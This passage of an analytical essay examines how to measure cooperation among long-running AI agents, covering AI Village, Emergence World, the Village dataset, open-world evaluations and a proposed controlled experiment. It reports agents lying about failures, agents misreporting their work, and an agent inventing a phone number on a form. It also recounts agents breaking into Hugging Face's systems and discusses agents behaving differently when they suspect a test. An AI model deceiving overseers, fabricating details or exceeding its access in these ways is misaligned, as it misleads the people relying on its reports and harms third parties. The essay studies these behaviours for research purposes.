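| TerraLingua without readable artifacts | Model, world, rules | Access to shared writing | Amount of text in each prompt |
| Emergence World's single-model worlds | Map, roles, rules, starting resources | Model | Capability of the models |

Binksmith's team noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies of Opus 4.5 over four months, but they could have missed a fairly large one. If each copy had pursued 17 weekly goals and succeeded at about half, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates would have been about 34 percentage points.

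The comparison is even weaker for cooperation. The two copies shared a group, so each could influence the other. They also acquired different reputations, since one agent wrote in its notes that the Claude Code copy had lied about its technical failure in the saboteur game. A small difference in software can become a lasting social difference, and after a few months it would be hard to separate the effects of the two.

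The chat rooms sort agents by ability, partly so that the best ones can work undistracted, as Binksmith explains. If the agents in #best cooperate more smoothly, the reason may be that their models are better, or that a group of four is easier to coordinate than a larger one. Assigning agents to rooms at random would remove the first explanation, and making the rooms the same size would remove the second.

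The room split allows one more comparison. When a developer releases a stronger model, the agent running the older one presumably moves from #best to #rest, where it keeps its model and notes but gets new teammates. One move would prove little, since the goal usually changes every week as well. But an analyst could collect all such moves, compare each agent's behaviour in the weeks before and after, and use the agents that stayed in #rest to allow for changes that affected everyone. This is probably the best evidence the existing record could provide about the effect of teammates.

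Tekofsky found that agents working alone were about as effective as the group. Single-agent runs show whether using a group is worthwhile, but not whether its members cooperate, because a lone agent has no teammates to cooperate with.

Ablations come closest to isolating a cause, but making TerraLingua's shared texts unreadable also shortened the agents' prompts. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have replaced the shared texts with irrelevant ones of the same length.

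Among the long runs, Emergence World's five parallel worlds come closest to a controlled experiment. Akkil and colleagues gave them all the same schedule of weather and news, so neither explains why the worlds turned out differently. These shared events could still have affected all five, and the results may depend on that fortnight's news. The platform lets operators switch off the live feeds and stage shocks, such as a sudden shortage of resources. Running several identical worlds and imposing a shortage on half of them would test cooperation much more directly than changing the model.

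### Memorable episodes and written histories

Most of what the public knows about the Village comes from blog posts, and the staff choose what goes into them. Binksmith writes that the agents produce so much that "we can only surface a fraction of it", and that his team misses a great deal. The staff are likely to post about a manifesto about a hostile adversary, but not about two agents that quietly kept a promise for a month.

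The staff's comparison with the Hugging Face incident shows how selection can shape a comparison even when the authors are candid about it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* matches many of the surprises in OpenAI's report to episodes in the Village, including self-appointed leaders, division of labour and agents that accept dubious instructions. The authors acknowledge that they are matching episodes in hindsight. With well over a year of records to search, they could probably have found a counterpart to almost any behaviour.

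The settings were also very different. OpenAI had about 1,200 instances of two models, mostly working on their own and without an approved way to communicate, while the Village's agents have a group chat and an address for help. To its credit, the comparison also includes mismatches. For example, the Village's agents had not been observed taking up new goals for the good of the collective. Predictions written before OpenAI published its report would have been a much better test of whether watching the Village helps people foresee such incidents.

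Model-written histories add another layer of selection. AI Digest's summary of the rescue in June 2026 says "the entire village" changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's mind, but GPT-5.1 had been reluctant to leave its game. The summary also emphasizes network diagnostics, while AI Village's own account focuses on nine minutes of conversation. Someone who read only the summary might conclude that agents recover when they test their beliefs, while someone who read only the other account might conclude that they recover when friends intervene.

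These summaries are likely to make the agents look better than they were. According to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the page where researchers can request the full records, the models that wrote the summaries could not see inside the agents' computer sessions. They therefore had only what the agents said about their work. Anyone who measured cooperation from the summaries would count what agents promised to do more reliably than what they did.

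### The Village dataset

The dataset is large and detailed, but it covers only one village. It has about 123,000 chat messages, 37,000 computer sessions and 165,000 memory entries. It also has 1.14 million turns of computer use, each with the agent's action and usually a screenshot.

AI Digest reviews each request for access and asks researchers not to train AI systems on the data without permission. It updates the files roughly weekly and has removed passwords and some personal information. A changelog gives the dates of changes to prompts, tools, memory and membership, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a new instruction for a change in an agent's character. But the Village's code is not public, and the export leaves out the exact prompts. Outsiders can therefore check what an agent did, but they can't be certain of everything it was shown, or restart the Village from an earlier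 day.

AI Digest warns that agents misreport events and advises researchers to check agents' accounts against the screenshots. The day numbers can also mislead. AI Digest's timeline gives 3 November 2025 as Day 216, which is right only if the count includes weekends, when the agents rarely run. An analyst who took day numbers for working days would overestimate the running time by about 40%.

Even simple counts can mislead. According to the example script that comes with the data, Claude agents have said "genuinely" 2.3 times as often as all the other agents combined. That ratio partly depends on how many Claude agents there are and how much they write. A count of helpful messages would have the same flaw unless it accounted for how often each agent could have helped.

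Research on the data is at an early stage. AI Digest's index of publications, *Interactive AI explainers*, lists a guest post on Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "natural case study of compounding misalignment" and another post on persuasion by Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Judging by their titles, these posts concern one or two agents, not trends across the whole group. AI Digest has announced grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for exploring the data. Before the data's release, outsiders such as Kozobarich and Horwitz watched the agents for many hours and took notes.

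One question Binksmith would like researchers to answer is how the agents' cooperativeness varies over time. The group's average can rise without any agent becoming more cooperative. Suppose two agents each help a teammate in 40% of the cases where they could, and then two newer agents join who each help in 80%. The average rises from 40% to 60%. Following the same agents through the whole period would avoid this error, but their teammates, instructions and goals would still have changed.

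### The case for watching agents in the open

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this kind of study an open-world evaluation. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, they argue for long, messy, real-world tasks, assessed by reading a few runs closely. These evaluations typically take place among live users or services, last for days or weeks, and let humans step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested. The paper's examples include the AI Village, Project Vend, Cursor's browser and Carlini's compiler. Tekofsky co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent endorsement of the Village.

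They argue that any task precise enough for a program to grade is also precise enough for a developer to train on, so a high score may not reflect a general ability. Scores can also be too low, for example when an agent fails a web task because it can't get past a CAPTCHA.

As a demonstration, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 publish an iPhone app. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple, which approved it ten days later. Humans stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of some login details. The logs also showed that the agent had made up a telephone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the missing login. A test that recorded only whether the app was published would have missed the made-up number.

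The best reason to study cooperation outside controlled experiments is that experimenters can only test the failures they have thought of. Someone designing a game about a shared lake would not think of including an imaginary contact list or a running count of supposed manipulation attempts. Several such failures have occurred in the Village, and experimenters could now reproduce them in a sandbox.

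Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations are hard to repeat. They also can't cleanly rank models, because one agent's results may vary more from run to run than two agents' results differ from each other. The internet changes too, so a task repeated a year later is slightly different. Publishing the logs allows others to check an analysis but not to rerun the events.

These evaluations aim mainly to find the most an agent can achieve when humans clear incidental obstacles out of its way. One success at publishing an app under those conditions shows that the agent can do it. But cooperation in the strict sense depends on what an agent ordinarily does when it is tempted to do otherwise, so its best performance is weak evidence that it cooperates.

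The paper also recommends recording exactly when, why and how humans step in, but its own survey lists the human role in the Village as "setup-only". This doesn't fit Binksmith's account of one to four steering messages in a typical week. A reader who relied on the survey would think the agents were more independent than they were.

### Agents that suspect a test

Agents may behave differently when they think someone is testing them, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Tekofsky reports that in early 2025 the Village's agents occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend events in person. By the end of the year, they more often assumed they were in training or an evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reasoned, "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation".

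The agent was wrong to call the Village a simulation, since its emails and donations are real. It is also unclear how much the phrase affected the agent's behaviour. An agent might write "in this simulation" as a figure of speech and go on treating people as real. Or it might believe it, and help its teammates because it expects a grader to approve, or let them down because it thinks nobody can be harmed. Since the belief could make an agent either more or less cooperative, an observer can't correct for it by simply trusting the agents less.

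Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it. They argue that hiding a test from a capable model is increasingly impractical, and that awareness matters less for a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. By the same reasoning, awareness should matter little for coordination, since two agents that merge their code without a conflict have shown that they can coordinate, whether or not they suspect a test. Awareness matters much more for cooperation, which depends on what an agent chooses to do, because an agent that shares its credits when it suspects a test may keep them otherwise.

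To test whether agents act differently when they know they are being studied, experimenters could truthfully tell some groups that researchers will study their conduct and give others only a description of the work. If both sets of groups kept their agreements equally often, awareness would be less of a worry, although agents in the second set might still guess that they were being studied.

### A feasible experiment

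A better study could be shorter and smaller than the Village. It could run eight copies of a group of four agents, with each agent in the group from a different developer. All the groups would start on the same day with empty memories, the same prompts and a scaffold that nobody changes during the run. They would work eight hours each weekday for two weeks.

Each agent would build its own learning game, and each group would share a fixed number of human testing hours. The staff would judge each game and the group's combined result. An agent could improve its own game by using more than its agreed share of the hours, which would leave less for its teammates. Most Village goals don't create this kind of temptation, and here the experimenters would know how large it was.

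A second set of eight groups would do the same task, but each evening the scaffold would delete from the agents' notes any record of how their teammates had used the testers' time. If cooperation depends on remembering who broke an agreement, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these groups should break more agreements than the first set.

The researchers would decide on their measures before the start. They could measure cooperation by the share of agents that stayed within their agreed hours and by how often an agent gave up some of its time when a teammate needed it. To measure coordination, they could count duplicated tasks and working features. They would take the hours from the booking system rather than from the agents' reports, and the people scoring the games would not know which set a group belonged to. The researchers would publish the results of every group.

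Staff would follow a written rule, such as repairing technical faults but giving no advice, and log every intervention. Beforehand, a trial run would help them find problems in the setup. The groups would also need separate accounts and testers, because groups that met online could copy one another and would no longer be independent.

For the baseline, eight single agents would each build all four games with as many running hours as a whole group, which is 4 × 80, or 320 hours. An agent running around the clock could finish in two weeks. The researchers would choose the models in advance, two agents from each developer, to avoid selecting an agent afterwards that had done well by luck. Comparing the groups with this baseline would measure the coordination gain, and comparing the two sets of groups would measure the effect of memory on cooperation.

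Each set would take 2,560 agent-hours. Assuming 15 agents run 20 hours a week, the Village's June 2026 budget works out to roughly $8 per agent-hour, so all three sets would cost about $60,000, as much as running the Village for six months. This excludes pay for testers and staff, and the newest models may cost more.

Two weeks might be too short. In Emergence World, the first suspicious pleas for credits appeared after about 200 hours of continuous running, and these groups would run for only 80. A five-week study would reach 200 hours and cost about $150,000.

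Even then, the experiment could detect only large effects. If all eight groups with full memories kept their agreements, the lower bound on the probability of doing so would be 63%. If four of the eight forgetful groups also kept theirs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If only three did, that chance would be just under 3%. To detect smaller effects, the researchers would need to run more groups, since adding agents to the existing groups would help little.
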